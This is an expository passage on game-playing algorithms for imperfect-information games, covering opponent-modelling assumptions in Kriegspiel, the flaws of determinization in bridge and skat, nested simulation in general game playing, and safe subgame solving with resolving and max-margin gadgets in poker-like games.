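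According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people usually reason at level 1 or 2, even with plenty of time and writing materials. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, also place a substantial fraction of players at these levels in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and find that players with more experience or greater cognitive ability reason at higher levels. In Kneeland's experiment, reported in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015), 93 percent of participants were rational and 71 percent also believed that others were. Only 44 percent also believed that others believed in other players' rationality, and 22 percent went at least one order further.

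People may reason at low levels partly because they have a low opinion of the other players. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) paired participants with computer players that the participants knew were fully rational, and the participants reasoned at higher levels. Level-k experiments also count steps of reasoning about choices, whereas the links in a chain describe what players know about a hidden state. The two are related, since an opponent who reasons only two steps ahead is unlikely to act on a difference in ninth-order knowledge. But a stronger opponent may be able to exploit a player who assumes this limit.

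### Three assumptions about the opponent

A program can avoid the chain of knowledge by making a simple assumption about how the opponent moves. Parker and colleagues compare three:

- A *paranoid* player, as described earlier, prepares for the best reply from an opponent who can foresee even random choices.
- A *minimax* player prepares for the best reply from an opponent who knows only the probabilities of the player's moves, as in equilibrium play.
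- An *overconfident* player assumes that the opponent moves at random.

Suppose a convoy can take a short road or a long one, and an opponent sets an ambush on one of them. On the short road, the convoy earns 5 if it avoids the ambush and loses 3 if it does not. On the long road, it earns 1 if it avoids the ambush and loses 1 if it does not. Each of the three assumptions leads to a different plan.

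| Assumption | Plan | Average against a random ambush | Average against an opponent who knows the plan's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| paranoid | always the long road | 0 | −1 |
| minimax | the short road one time in five | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| overconfident | always the short road | 1 | −3 |

The paranoid player takes the long road because its worst result is −1, compared with −3 for the short road. The overconfident player takes the short road because its average result is 1, compared with 0 for the long road. The minimax player gets the same result on average wherever the opponent sets the ambush.

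In a larger game, the paranoid player judges each move by its worst result across every history in the information set and every reply by the opponent. If one move wins in thousands of histories but loses in a single one, and another always draws, the paranoid player chooses the second. In Kriegspiel, almost every information set contains some history in which the player loses whatever happens. All moves then look equally bad, and the paranoid player in effect moves at random.

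### Testing the assumptions

*Overconfidence or Paranoia?* (Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, 2006) tested paranoid and overconfident Kriegspiel programs that differed only in their assumption about the opponent. Each program sampled as many possible histories as it could in 30 seconds per move and searched one, two or three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. Each match had 500 games, with the colours divided equally. A game was a draw after 160 moves, or after 50 without a capture or pawn move.

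The programs played each other, a program that moved at random, and HS, an earlier program that treated Kriegspiel as a collection of ordinary chess games. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the program named first. The remaining games were draws.

| Moves searched | Overconfident v. random | Paranoid v. random | Overconfident v. HS | Paranoid v. HS | Overconfident v. paranoid |
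|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–1 | 5–2 | 19–5 | 2–7 | 8–1 |
| 2 | 50–1 | 29–3 | 16–7 | 5–5 | 19–5 |
| 3 | 32–5 | 22–4 | 10–18 | 4–14 | 16–14 |

The last column pairs programs that searched equally far. The overconfident program won more games than it lost in eight of the full set of nine pairings. In the other, it lost 16–17 while searching three moves ahead against a paranoid program that searched two. Parker and colleagues give different figures for these matches in the later chapter that also describes the minimax assumption, with the overconfident program ahead in all nine.

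Searching more moves ahead often made the programs weaker. It left less time for sampling, so the average number of histories per move fell from 1,683 when searching one move ahead to 321 for two and 67 for three. It also applied a wrong assumption about the opponent more times. Increasing the time per move from 30 to 90 seconds helped the overconfident program that searched three moves ahead, raising its win rate against the random program from 32 to 43 percent. Extra time helped the paranoid programs less, because they look for the worst case and usually find a bad enough history quickly.

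The chapter also reports tests in three simpler games where the experimenters could choose what share of each player's moves to hide. Two used artificial game trees with randomly generated results, and the third was a simplified version of kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits. Every game lasted ten moves, and the programs searched to the end.

With nothing hidden, the two assumptions did equally well in the artificial games. Parker and colleagues prove that this must happen if every game ends in a win or a loss. A move that forces a win averages 1 even against random replies, and any other move averages less, so the overconfident player also finds the winning move. Once some moves were hidden, the overconfident program did better in both artificial games. It generally did better in kalah too, and its advantage grew as more moves were hidden. The paranoid program did slightly better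 in kalah with nothing hidden, and otherwise did better there only with two choices per move and 40 percent or less of the moves hidden.

### Why overconfidence won

Paranoia failed partly because it made the program rate unequal moves as equal. The overconfident program could still rate a move that worked in most histories above one that worked in few. Its assumption that the opponent moves at random may also be less wrong than it looks. Suppose the opponent has ten moves, each best in a tenth of the histories the player considers possible. Even a perfectly rational opponent then seems to choose at random, because the player does not know which history is true.

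The opponents were also weak. A paranoid player prepares for excellent replies, which these programs seldom found. Even the best of them won only about half its games against an opponent that moved at random, and Parker and colleagues acknowledge that HS and the overconfident program may not be good Kriegspiel players. Obscuro won 1,000 games in a row against a random opponent, although weak opponents are easier to beat in Fog of War chess, where players see more and win by capturing the king.

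None of the programs used the minimax assumption, which leads to equilibrium play, so the experiments compare only the two extremes. Either extreme can win. Parker and colleagues construct one small game in which the paranoid player gains an average of 0.25 from the overconfident one, and another in which the result is reversed. Against a strong opponent, an overconfident player leaves threats unanswered because it expects the opponent to move at random and probably miss them.

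Both extremes also remove any reason to conceal or bluff. A random opponent moves the same way whatever they have seen, and a paranoid player assumes the opponent already knows everything worth hiding. Under the minimax assumption, the opponent responds to what they have seen but may be wrong about the rest, so a player can gain by changing the opponent's beliefs.

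## Why sampling possible positions misjudges information

Ordinary chess programs search through positions that both players can see. The simplest way to reuse such a search in a game with hidden state is *determinization*, which means guessing the hidden state and then searching as if both players could see it. A program that works this way chooses a move in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of histories from the information set, for instance by dealing the unseen cards at random.
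2. Try each available move in each sample, and solve or estimate the rest of the game with everything visible.
3. Average each move's results over all the samples.
4. Play the move with the best average.

In the earlier game with two boxes, suppose the player first decides whether to guess, take the safe payment of 0.6 or pay for the look, and picks a box afterwards. In each sample, the search opens whichever box holds the prize, so guessing always earns 1, while looking earns only 0.9 because of the fee. The program therefore decides to guess, but it then has to open a box without knowing where the prize is, and earns 0.5 on average. More samples would not help, since they would all give the same answer.

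The mistake arises because the program postpones choosing a box. If opening the left box were one of the moves being compared, it would succeed in half the samples, and the average in step 3 would be the correct 0.5.

Determinization also gives a program no reason to hide information, because in each sample the opponent sees the whole position too. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 either chooses first, in secret, or leaves the game and loses 0.6. If Player 1 chooses at random, Player 2 can only break even on average. But in every sample Player 2 sees the choice and beats it, so Player 1 appears certain to lose 1 by playing. The program therefore leaves and loses 0.6, although it would break even on average by playing at random.

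*The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives a similar example from a bridge hand. The declarer may throw away the King of spades, because a defender who saw every card would always capture it with the Ace. In real play, the declarer could lead a small spade from the dummy, and the defender might hold back the Ace and let the King win.

### Strategy fusion

*Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) studies search methods for bridge and traces the failures of determinization to two separate errors. Neither goes away when a program examines more samples.

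*Strategy fusion* is choosing different moves in positions that the player cannot tell apart. In the two-box game, the search opens the left box in some samples and the right box in others, although the player has to make one choice for all of them. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the error with a game that has two equally likely hidden states, called worlds. Moving right wins 1 in both worlds. Moving left leads to a choice between two moves, one of which wins only in world 1 and the other only in world 2.

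In each sample the search finds the winning move on the left, so left and right both appear to be certain wins. A program that breaks the tie by going left will win only half the time. If moving right lost in both worlds, the program would correctly go left, though it would still overestimate its chances. Strategy fusion therefore harms the program's play only when a better move is available.

Cazenave and Ventos give a bridge example from Ginsberg, who wrote the program GIB. The dummy holds the King, Jack, 10 and 7 of spades and the declarer the Ace, 9, 8 and 6. The declarer can trap the missing Queen on either side, but has to guess which defender has it. Each sample fixes the Queen's location, so a determinizing program counts four certain spade tricks, when the true chance of taking all four is about half. During the bidding, the program may therefore bid a contract that it has only an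 even chance of making. A good declarer would also play other suits first, to learn more about the defenders' hands before guessing. The program's samples show no benefit from doing so, because the Queen's location is already given in each one.

### Non-locality

*Non-locality* means the value of a position depends on choices elsewhere in the game tree, because opponents steer towards positions they prefer. In ordinary chess, by contrast, a program can judge a position by looking only at what may follow from it.

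Long and colleagues' example again has two equally likely worlds, but now Player 1 knows which is true. Player 1 can end the game at once, which wins in world 1 and loses in world 2, or let Player 2 move. Player 2 has two replies, one correct in each world. A program playing as Player 2 samples the worlds equally often, finds that each reply works in half the samples, and picks one at random. But in world 1, Player 1 would have ended the game and won. Player 2 can therefore infer from having a turn that world 2 is the true one, and always reply correctly.

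The clue is that Player 1 did not make a certain move, but Player 2's search never visits the part of the tree containing that move. Bridge players often draw such inferences. In one of Cazenave and Ventos's hands, West leads a small club, which a defender with the Queen of clubs would not have done in that situation. A human declarer concludes that the Queen is elsewhere, but GIB plays as if West might have it.

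A program could correct for this by weighting its samples with Bayes' rule, as described earlier, but it would need to know the opponent's strategy.

### Curing one error and not the other

Frank and Basin also showed that a program can avoid strategy fusion and still suffer from non-locality. Cazenave and Ventos reproduce a game tree with three equally likely worlds. The opponents know which world is the true one and choose whether the game goes to position D or E. The program moves next, without knowing which world it is in.

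| Program's move | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left at D | win | loss | loss |
| right at D | loss | win | win |
| best move at E | win | loss | loss |

Suppose the program avoids strategy fusion by choosing a single move at D for all three worlds. Right wins in two worlds and left in only one, so the program moves right. The opponents then go to D in world 1 and to E in worlds 2 and 3, and the program loses in all three worlds. If it moved left at D, it would win in world 1 wherever the opponents went.

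Ordinary determinization happens to give the correct value before the opponents' move, which is one win in three. It finds a win at both D and E in world 1, but in the other two worlds the opponents can go to E, where the program loses. If the game reached D, however, the program would sample all three worlds equally, take the right-hand branch and lose.

Cazenave and Ventos's algorithm, αμ, keeps a list of each plan's result in every world. It discards a plan only if another does at least as well in every world. Both moves at D therefore stay on the list until the algorithm combines them with the result at E. Moving left then still wins in world 1, while moving right no longer wins in any world. The algorithm assumes that the opponents can see all the cards, so it corrects the declarer's plans without giving the declarer any reason to conceal or bluff.

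These corrections can matter a great deal in difficult hands. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998) tested programs on a large set of problems from an expert bridge text. They report that sampling solved 66 percent of the problems and their best new method solved over 95 percent. That method also exposed five errors in the book.

### A contest to test the value of information

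In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and has to play it without further help from its designers. The organisers of a general game playing contest at the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence designed three games to test whether programs could value information. *General Game Playing with Imperfect Information* (Schofield and Thielscher, 2019) reports that none of the programs entered in the contest could do this.

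- In Number Guessing, a player has to find a number from 1 to 16. The player can ask whether it is less than some other number, or announce a guess and then make it. The score starts to fall after five moves.
- In Banker and Thief, a banker divides $100 between two banks and keeps whatever is left in one of them at the end. That bank has a faulty alarm, and a thief who identifies it can take everything inside.
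- In Battleships in Fog, each player has a ship on a separate grid and can fire at a square, move the ship, or scan for the enemy. A scan reveals the enemy ship's exact location, but the enemy learns of the scan.

In the first game, a determinizing program announces a guess immediately because each sample includes the number, and it is right one time in 16. As the banker, it puts all the money in its own bank and loses it. In the third game, it fires at random and never scans.

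### Simulating players who cannot see

Schofield and Thielscher's own program, HyperPlay, made the same mistakes. It keeps a set of histories that fit its observations and rates each move by playing random games from them. Their paper *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing to Incomplete-Information Models* introduces a successor, HyperPlay-II, which takes each sampled history and replays the game from the beginning as if that history were the true one. A simulated copy of HyperPlay plays each role, drawing its own samples and receiving only the observations a player in that role would have had. HyperPlay-II then rates the move by the outcome of the simulated game.

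The Exploding Bomb game shows how HyperPlay and HyperPlay-II value information differently. Someone has armed a bomb with a red or a blue wire, and the player scores 100 for cutting the right one, or 90 if they first ask which it is. HyperPlay cuts at random in its trial games, so it rates asking at 90/2 = 45 and not asking at 100/2 = 50. In HyperPlay-II's simulations, a player who has asked has only samples with the correct wire, and always cuts it, so asking is rated at 90. A player who has not asked still has samples of both colours and is right half the time, so not asking is rated at 50.

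In Spy vs. Spy, the player who arms the bomb decides whether to tell the opponent which wire to cut, and receives a penalty of 20 for keeping quiet. HyperPlay rates telling at 60 and keeping quiet at 40, because its simulated opponent cuts at random either way. HyperPlay-II simulates an opponent who uses this information, which lowers the rating for telling to 20.

| Game | HyperPlay | HyperPlay-II |
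|---|---|---|
| Exploding Bomb | cuts without asking | asks, then cuts the right wire |
| Spy vs. Spy | tells the opponent | keeps quiet |
| Number Guessing | guesses at once | asks until its simulations agree on the number |
| Banker and Thief | puts $100 in its own bank | puts $40 in its own bank and $60 in the other |
| Battleships in Fog | fires at random | scans, then fires |

The plan in Banker and Thief works only against a thief who goes for the larger sum. A thief who knew the plan would take the $40, so a banker who faces the same thief repeatedly would need a mixed strategy. HyperPlay-II also simulates its opponents as copies of the older program, which assigns no value to information.

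Schofield and Thielscher describe a cooperative bomb game that HyperPlay-II cannot play. One player sees the wire and names a colour to a partner, who then cuts a wire. A person would name the wire's colour and expect the partner to understand. But the rules do not connect the named colour with the wire, so the program treats them as unrelated labels.

Nested simulation also takes a lot of computation. If a player has b moves per turn and a game lasts d turns, the work grows in proportion to b·d² for HyperPlay and b²·d⁴ for HyperPlay-II. In an example with eight moves per turn, ten turns and the same sampling settings for both programs, HyperPlay visits 1,280 positions and HyperPlay-II about two million. Schofield and Thielscher at first reported that HyperPlay-II needed no more computing than HyperPlay because it needed fewer samples. In 2019 they found that it visited about ten times as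 many positions in every game they tested. Attempts to skip unpromising simulations helped in only one game out of five. They recommend HyperPlay unless a game requires players to value information.

### Why determinization still wins at bridge and skat

Ginsberg called the bridge programs of the early 1990s "hopelessly weak". His own 1998 program, GIB, relied mainly on determinization and used other techniques to correct some of the errors this caused. By 2001 GIB had a claim to be the strongest bridge program in the world and played at roughly the level of human experts. Determinization has also produced expert programs for skat, a German card game in which one player plays against two others.

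Long and colleagues looked for properties of a game that would explain this success. They identified three:

- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that all the final moves available at the end of a game lead to the same result. If it is high, the last decisions rarely matter.
- *Bias* is how strongly the game favours one player.
- The *disambiguation factor* is how quickly a player's information set shrinks during play.

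To test the three properties, the researchers generated artificial games in which the players made eight moves in all, with two choices for each move. Each player had eight possible private states. For every combination of the properties, a determinizing program played 20,000 games against a near-exact equilibrium strategy.

The program did worst when leaf correlation was low. If the last move can always change the result, a search with full information finds a win at the end of almost every line, so early moves appear not to matter. More bias helped a little. Rapid disambiguation helped a lot, because the game soon had no hidden information. The program also lost little when there was almost no disambiguation, but luck decided most of those games, so a player who moved at random lost little too.

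Skat and hearts have properties that favour determinization. Their leaf correlation ranges from 0.8 to nearly 1, and every card played reveals something, which gives a disambiguation factor of about 0.6. In artificial games with similar values, determinization lost only about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium strategy, on a scale from −1 to 1, and scored about 0.4 more than random play.

Long and colleagues also measured the loss directly in skat endings. About 15 percent of games are still undecided with three tricks to go. In those games, determinization lost an average of 0.42 tournament points compared with a computed strategy, which averages out to 0.063 points per deal over all deals. Over a tournament of 180 deals, that adds up to about 11 points, while luck alone typically moves a player's total by hundreds. This estimate leaves out mistakes made earlier in the hand.

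Kuhn's three-card poker game has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of 0, since neither player sees the other's card until the end. A determinizing Player 2 who holds the Queen and faces a bet samples the Jack and the King equally often. Calling breaks even on average and folding loses the ante, so the program always calls. It never bluffs with the Jack, because in each sample Player 1 sees the Jack and calls.

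Player 1 can exploit both habits by betting every King and never bluffing. Player 1 then earns an average of $1.50 with the King, breaks even with the Queen and loses $1 with the Jack. That is an average profit of 1/6 of a dollar per hand, compared with a loss of 1/18 of a dollar in equilibrium. But the program loses nothing extra against an equilibrium opponent, whose betting frequencies make calling and folding equally good for the program. A program with a serious weakness can therefore still have a good record against opponents who do not adapt.

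Long and colleagues did not measure a board game with hidden moves. Fog of War chess would probably suit sampling less well than skat does, because its information sets can grow again during play and a single move can lose the king.

### One tree for many positions

Later programs still sample possible positions but no longer solve each one separately. Many use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a game tree by playing many trial games, most of them using moves that have done well so far. *Information-set tree search*, which Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse introduced in 2012, draws a new sample for each trial but records the results in a single tree, whose branching points represent information sets.

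In the two-box game, a player who has decided to guess reaches the same point in this tree wherever the prize is. Each box wins in half the trials there, so the rating for guessing falls to about 0.5 and the program pays to look. In larger games, some strategy fusion can remain. Arjonilla and colleagues point out that the search uses its early estimates to decide where to explore, and strategy fusion may already have distorted them.

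One proposed program postpones the step at which everything becomes visible. It builds a small game from the next few moves, in which players can act only on what they have seen, and uses determinization only to estimate the value of the positions at the end. It then solves the small game by choosing one plan for each information set. In the rock-paper-scissors example, looking two moves ahead is enough to include Player 2's reply. Player 2 must then reply without seeing Player 1's choice, so the program no longer evaluates the game as a loss of 1 for Player 1.

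Arjonilla and colleagues prove that a greater depth never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that searching to the end of a finite game removes strategy fusion entirely. In practice, though, a deeper small game needs many more samples. They tested depths of 1 to 3 against ordinary determinization with one second per move. In a 4 × 4 version of Fog of War chess, their program had 100 seconds per move and won 45 percent of games at depth 1, 65 percent at depth 2 and 80 percent at depth 3. Depth 1 is ordinary determinization, so having 100 times as long per move did little to improve its play.

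Postponement made no difference in a small trick-taking game or in Battleship, where both players see most of what happens. At depth 3, it did better than information-set tree search in the three games with hidden moves. It does not address non-locality, since doing so would require inferences from the opponent's earlier moves.

### Sampling one's own secrets

A program that samples only the opponent's secrets also has trouble bluffing. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave illustrate this in *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* with a tiny version of Liar's Dice. Two players each secretly roll a two-sided die. Suppose the program is Player 1 and rolls a one. It can announce either "I have a one" or "I have a two". In every sample, Player 1 has a one and Player 2 can see it, so the lie always fails. The program therefore never lies, and an opponent who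 notices this can work out its die from its announcements.

Their remedy is to include some samples in which the program's own die shows the other number, because the opponent must consider that possibility too. A weight λ sets how often the program ignores its own die and samples from every position the public information allows. At λ = 0.5, each of the two positions with the program's true die has a probability of 37.5 percent, and each of the other two has 12.5 percent. The program works out a move for each number it might have rolled and combines the results, so it sometimes plays as if it had rolled a two.

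The table shows how much an opponent who knows the program's strategy can win on average, so lower numbers are better for the program. Leduc poker is a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting.

| λ | Liar's Dice, 2 dice | Liar's Dice, 3 dice | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.313 | 0.622 |
| 0.4 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.797 |
| 0.6 | 0.281 | 0.324 | 1.626 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.458 | 1.611 |

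Some mixing helps in Liar's Dice, where ordinary determinization gives away the most information, but in Leduc poker any substantial amount makes the program much easier to beat. A program that ignores its own cards does worst or nearly worst in all three games. The right λ varies with the game and the stage of play, and the experimenters had to find it by trial. In an equilibrium, by contrast, the frequency of bluffs follows from the stakes, as in the poker endgame described earlier.

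### MAPLE

AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Running the network accounts for most of the computing. A program that searches each of k samples separately, with N trials per search, runs the network k × N times. Information-set tree search uses a different sample in each trial, so it has to run the network again at every step of every trial, and the amount of computing depends on how deep the tree grows.

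*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The program draws a fixed set of samples, five in the main experiments, and searches one tree for all of them. In each trial it follows a line of moves through the tree, drops any sample in which a move on that line is illegal, and averages the network's evaluations of the rest. With k samples and N trials, this takes at most k × N network evaluations. A second network compares 50 candidate positions with what the player has observed and selects the five that fit best. It learns during self-play, so its selections adapt to changes in how the program plays.

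Li and colleagues tested MAPLE in Phantom Go, a version of Go played here on a 9 × 9 board, and Dark Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of an 11 × 11 board. In both games, players cannot see the opponent's pieces, and a referee rejects illegal moves. The comparison program, AlphaZe\*\*, searches each sample separately. Each program played 1,500 games against the same six opponents.

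| Program | Wins in Phantom Go | Wins in Dark Hex |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe\*\* | 59% | 68% |
| MAPLE with random samples | 77% | 61% |
| MAPLE with selected samples | 88% | 82% |

With random samples, the single tree clearly improved play in Phantom Go but worsened it in Dark Hex. The larger board allows many more positions, and five random ones may be a poor guide to the true one. The opponents were earlier versions of the same three programs, so these results do not show how MAPLE would fare against a player who tried to exploit it. Li and colleagues also leave open how much strategy fusion remains.

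### Legends of Code and Magic

In some games the hidden state is so large that there are few practical alternatives to determinization. Legends of Code and Magic is a card game for programs in which each player builds a deck and then battles with it. A battle starts with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states. Sound subgame solving, which the best poker programs use, would have to list them all, which is infeasible. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network and does not search.

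Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, first measured Long and colleagues' three properties. Leaf correlation was high, and information sets shrank quickly as players used their cards. The game hardly favoured either side. In the artificial games, such balance made determinization slightly worse, but the other two properties matter more.

Rubin then trained a network to imitate the competition's runner-up and added a search. The program generates plans for a whole turn, samples the opponent's hand and deck, simulates one turn in reply, and chooses the plan with the best average result. In 10,000 games with identical decks for both sides, it beat ByteRL 51.35 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 50.37 to 52.33). The same network without the search won only 26.8 percent. Using more than 32 samples did not improve the results further.

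The program kept to the official limit of 200 milliseconds per move but used about 0.9 gigabytes of memory, over the limit of 256 megabytes. Rubin tested only the battles, not the choice of decks.

Rubin also trained attackers to find the weaknesses of each program. The attacker eventually won 90 percent of games against ByteRL, but only 62 percent against the search with 16 samples and 69 percent against the search with 64. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the searching programs knew the attacker's deck, so the difference may be smaller under competition conditions. The search made the program harder to exploit, but the attackers still won well over half their games, so it was not close to equilibrium play.

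## Why a position cannot be solved on its own

A chess program can ignore how the game reached the current position, because the best moves depend only on what can still happen. It can also split the game into parts, solve them one at a time, and discard each solution and recompute it when needed. This helped Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues to solve checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, in 2007. Limit hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size, has only 9 × 10¹⁷, but nobody had solved it when Burch, Johanson and Bowling took up the problem in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013). A complete strategy would have needed hundreds of terabytes of memory, and no known way of splitting a game with hidden state guaranteed that the separate solutions would fit together.

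Programs for games with hidden state often start with a *blueprint*, a strategy for the whole game prepared before play begins. During play, *subgame solving* tries to improve on the blueprint for the part of the game the players have reached. Unlike determinization, it accounts for the players' uncertainty, but a wrong assumption about earlier moves can make the new strategy worse than the blueprint.

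### A fixed belief about past moves

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows the danger with a variant of matching pennies. One player, the hider, chooses heads or tails. The other, the matcher, then chooses without seeing the hider's choice. The matcher wins 1 from the hider if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and nothing otherwise.

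If the hider chooses heads with probability p, the matcher wins p on average by choosing heads and 2(1 − p) by choosing tails. Both equal 2/3 when p = 2/3, and at any other p the matcher could win more. If the matcher chooses heads with probability q, the hider loses q on average by choosing heads and 2(1 − q) by choosing tails, which are also equal when q = 2/3. In equilibrium, both players therefore choose heads two-thirds of the time, and the matcher wins 2/3 on average.

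Now suppose the hider has chosen, and the matcher's program solves the rest of the game on the assumption that the hider chose heads with probability 2/3. Heads earns 2/3, tails earns 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and any mixture of the two earns the same, so the program could always choose heads. But a hider who expects this can switch to tails and lose nothing, so the strategy has an exploitability of 2/3, the whole value of the game.

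The belief was correct for equilibrium play, but acting on it was still unsafe. The matcher gains nothing by choosing heads exactly two times in three against a hider who keeps to 2/3. That frequency matters because it removes the hider's reason to change, and a search that starts after the hider's move does not account for such changes. This is another effect of non-locality, which means that a position's value depends on choices elsewhere in the tree.

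Subgame solving is *safe* if the new strategy can never be more exploitable than the blueprint, and *unsafe* otherwise. Solving with a fixed belief about the opponent's past play is unsafe even when the blueprint is an equilibrium.

### Letting the opponent quit

Burch and colleagues devised a remedy now called the *resolving gadget*. It adds one decision to the start of the subgame. The opponent, who knows their own private information, may quit and receive the value the blueprint already gave them, or continue into the subgame. The program weights the starting histories only by chance and the player's own earlier moves, without assuming how likely the opponent was to arrive with each piece of private information.

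Suppose the matcher's blueprint is to choose heads half the time. A hider with heads then loses 1/2 on average, and a hider with tails loses 1. A hider who quits loses the same amount, and the matcher looks for a new probability q of choosing heads.

| Hider's choice | Cost of quitting | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| heads | 1/2 | q |
| tails | 1 | 2(1 − q) |

The hider continues only if they would lose less than by quitting. To keep the hider from gaining by continuing, the matcher needs q to be at least 1/2 in the first row and at most 1/2 in the second, so the only solution is q = 1/2. Always choosing heads fails because a hider with tails would continue and lose 0 instead of 1. If the blueprint is the equilibrium strategy, the hider loses 2/3 by quitting in either row, and the only solution is q = 2/3. The gadget therefore prevents the mistake that the fixed belief allowed.

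The safety theorem covers any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, provided the subgame contains the whole common-knowledge set. Suppose the quitting values are the best results the opponent can get against the blueprint. If the player follows an equilibrium strategy of the gadget game inside the subgame and the blueprint everywhere else, the combined strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

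In the gadget game, the player can keep to the blueprint, so that the opponent gains nothing by continuing, and the opponent can always quit. The value of the gadget game is therefore the average of the quitting values, and an equilibrium strategy must hold the opponent to the quitting value or less, whatever the opponent privately knows. So in the full game, an opponent who looks for a better plan gets the same results as before outside the subgame and no better results inside it.

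The guarantee requires correct quitting values and an exact solution. With approximate ones, exploitability can rise somewhat.

### What safety costs

In the coin game, the gadget also prevented a useful change. Raising q from 1/2 to 2/3 would increase the matcher's guaranteed result from 1/2 to 2/3. But it would also reduce the hider's loss with tails from 1 to 2/3, and the gadget does not allow the opponent to gain with any private information, even if the gain would do no harm.

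Here the gain would be harmless, because a hider who chose tails against the blueprint was losing 1 when heads would have lost only 1/2. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) developed a method that lets the player give back such *gifts*, the amounts an opponent has already lost through mistakes. If the matcher gives back up to 1/2, a hider who chooses tails must still lose at least 1/2. Any q from 1/2 to 3/4 is then safe, including the equilibrium frequency. However, measuring a gift usually requires knowledge of the game outside the subgame.

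Without gifts, a bad blueprint can be impossible to repair. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the opponent chooses first, in secret, and the player's blueprint is to always play rock. An opponent who chose scissors always loses, and only always playing rock preserves that result. The gadget therefore returns the blueprint, even though it loses every time to an opponent who plays paper.

A second construction, the *max-margin gadget*, is designed to maximize the guaranteed improvement on the blueprint. The opponent chooses the private information with which the player's strategy has improved least, and the player tries to make that improvement as large as possible. Schmid published this work with Matej Moravčík and others in 2016, and his *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) lists it among the steps that led to the poker program DeepStack.

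*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) compares the two gadgets in a version of the coin game where the matcher has a third option, to forfeit and lose 1. Any match now wins 1 and a mismatch wins nothing, so in equilibrium the matcher chooses heads and tails equally often and earns 1/2. The blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise chooses heads.

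| Matcher's strategy | Result against heads | Result against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| blueprint: forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| always heads | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All four strategies solve the resolving gadget game, because none does worse than the blueprint against either choice. Only the third strategy solves the max-margin game, improving on the blueprint by 3/4 in both columns. The max-margin game therefore rules out the blueprint's pointless forfeits, but it also rules out the equilibrium strategy. The third strategy still does worse against tails than against heads, because the blueprint did and both results improved by the same amount.

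### Equal in the gadget game, unequal in the full game

Every solution of a max-margin game also solves the corresponding resolving game, and researchers long believed that the max-margin gadget was strictly better. In January 2026, Kubíček and colleagues disproved that belief and showed that the choice among solutions of the same gadget game can matter a great deal.

In the example, the state is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the state is 1, and Player 2 learns only whether it is 3. Both then choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In states 2 and 3, Player 1 wins 1 for a match and nothing otherwise. In state 1, Player 1 wins 2 for a match, 1 for playing heads against tails, and nothing for playing tails against heads.

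In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses heads with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 1/2 otherwise, and earns 7/9 on average. If a blueprint always chooses tails in state 1 but is otherwise the same, Player 2 answers with heads in states 1 and 2. Player 1 then earns 0 in state 1 and 1/2 in each of the others, for an average of 1/3, so the blueprint's exploitability is 7/9 − 1/3 = 4/9.

In the resolving gadget game, a Player 2 who knows that the state is 1 or 2 can quit and lose an average of 1/4. Player 2 always quits because continuing is too risky: Player 1 could earn at least 1 in state 1 by choosing heads. The game therefore never reaches Player 1's choice in state 1, so any choice there is part of an equilibrium. Always choosing tails and choosing heads with probability 2/3 are both solutions, but the first has a full-game exploitability of 4/9 and the second has an exploitability of 0. Both strategies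 also solve the max-margin game.

One remedy is to make the opponent take each option in the added decision with at least a tiny probability. Player 1 then has a reason to play well in state 1, because the game sometimes reaches it. The program can set these probabilities in proportion to how often the opponent's blueprint would have reached each point.

Kubíček and colleagues tested this refinement on blueprints of varying quality in two small card games and Liar's Dice. It reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases and did not increase it. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. The resolving gadget with refined solutions did about as well as unsafe solving and kept the safety guarantee, but needed more solver iterations. In Leduc poker it also did better than the max-margin gadget.

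### Solving by regret

Many programs solve both complete games and subgames with *counterfactual regret minimization*, which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2008. The program plays against itself for many rounds. At each information set, it keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the strategy it was using. This total is called the action's *regret*. In the basic version, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

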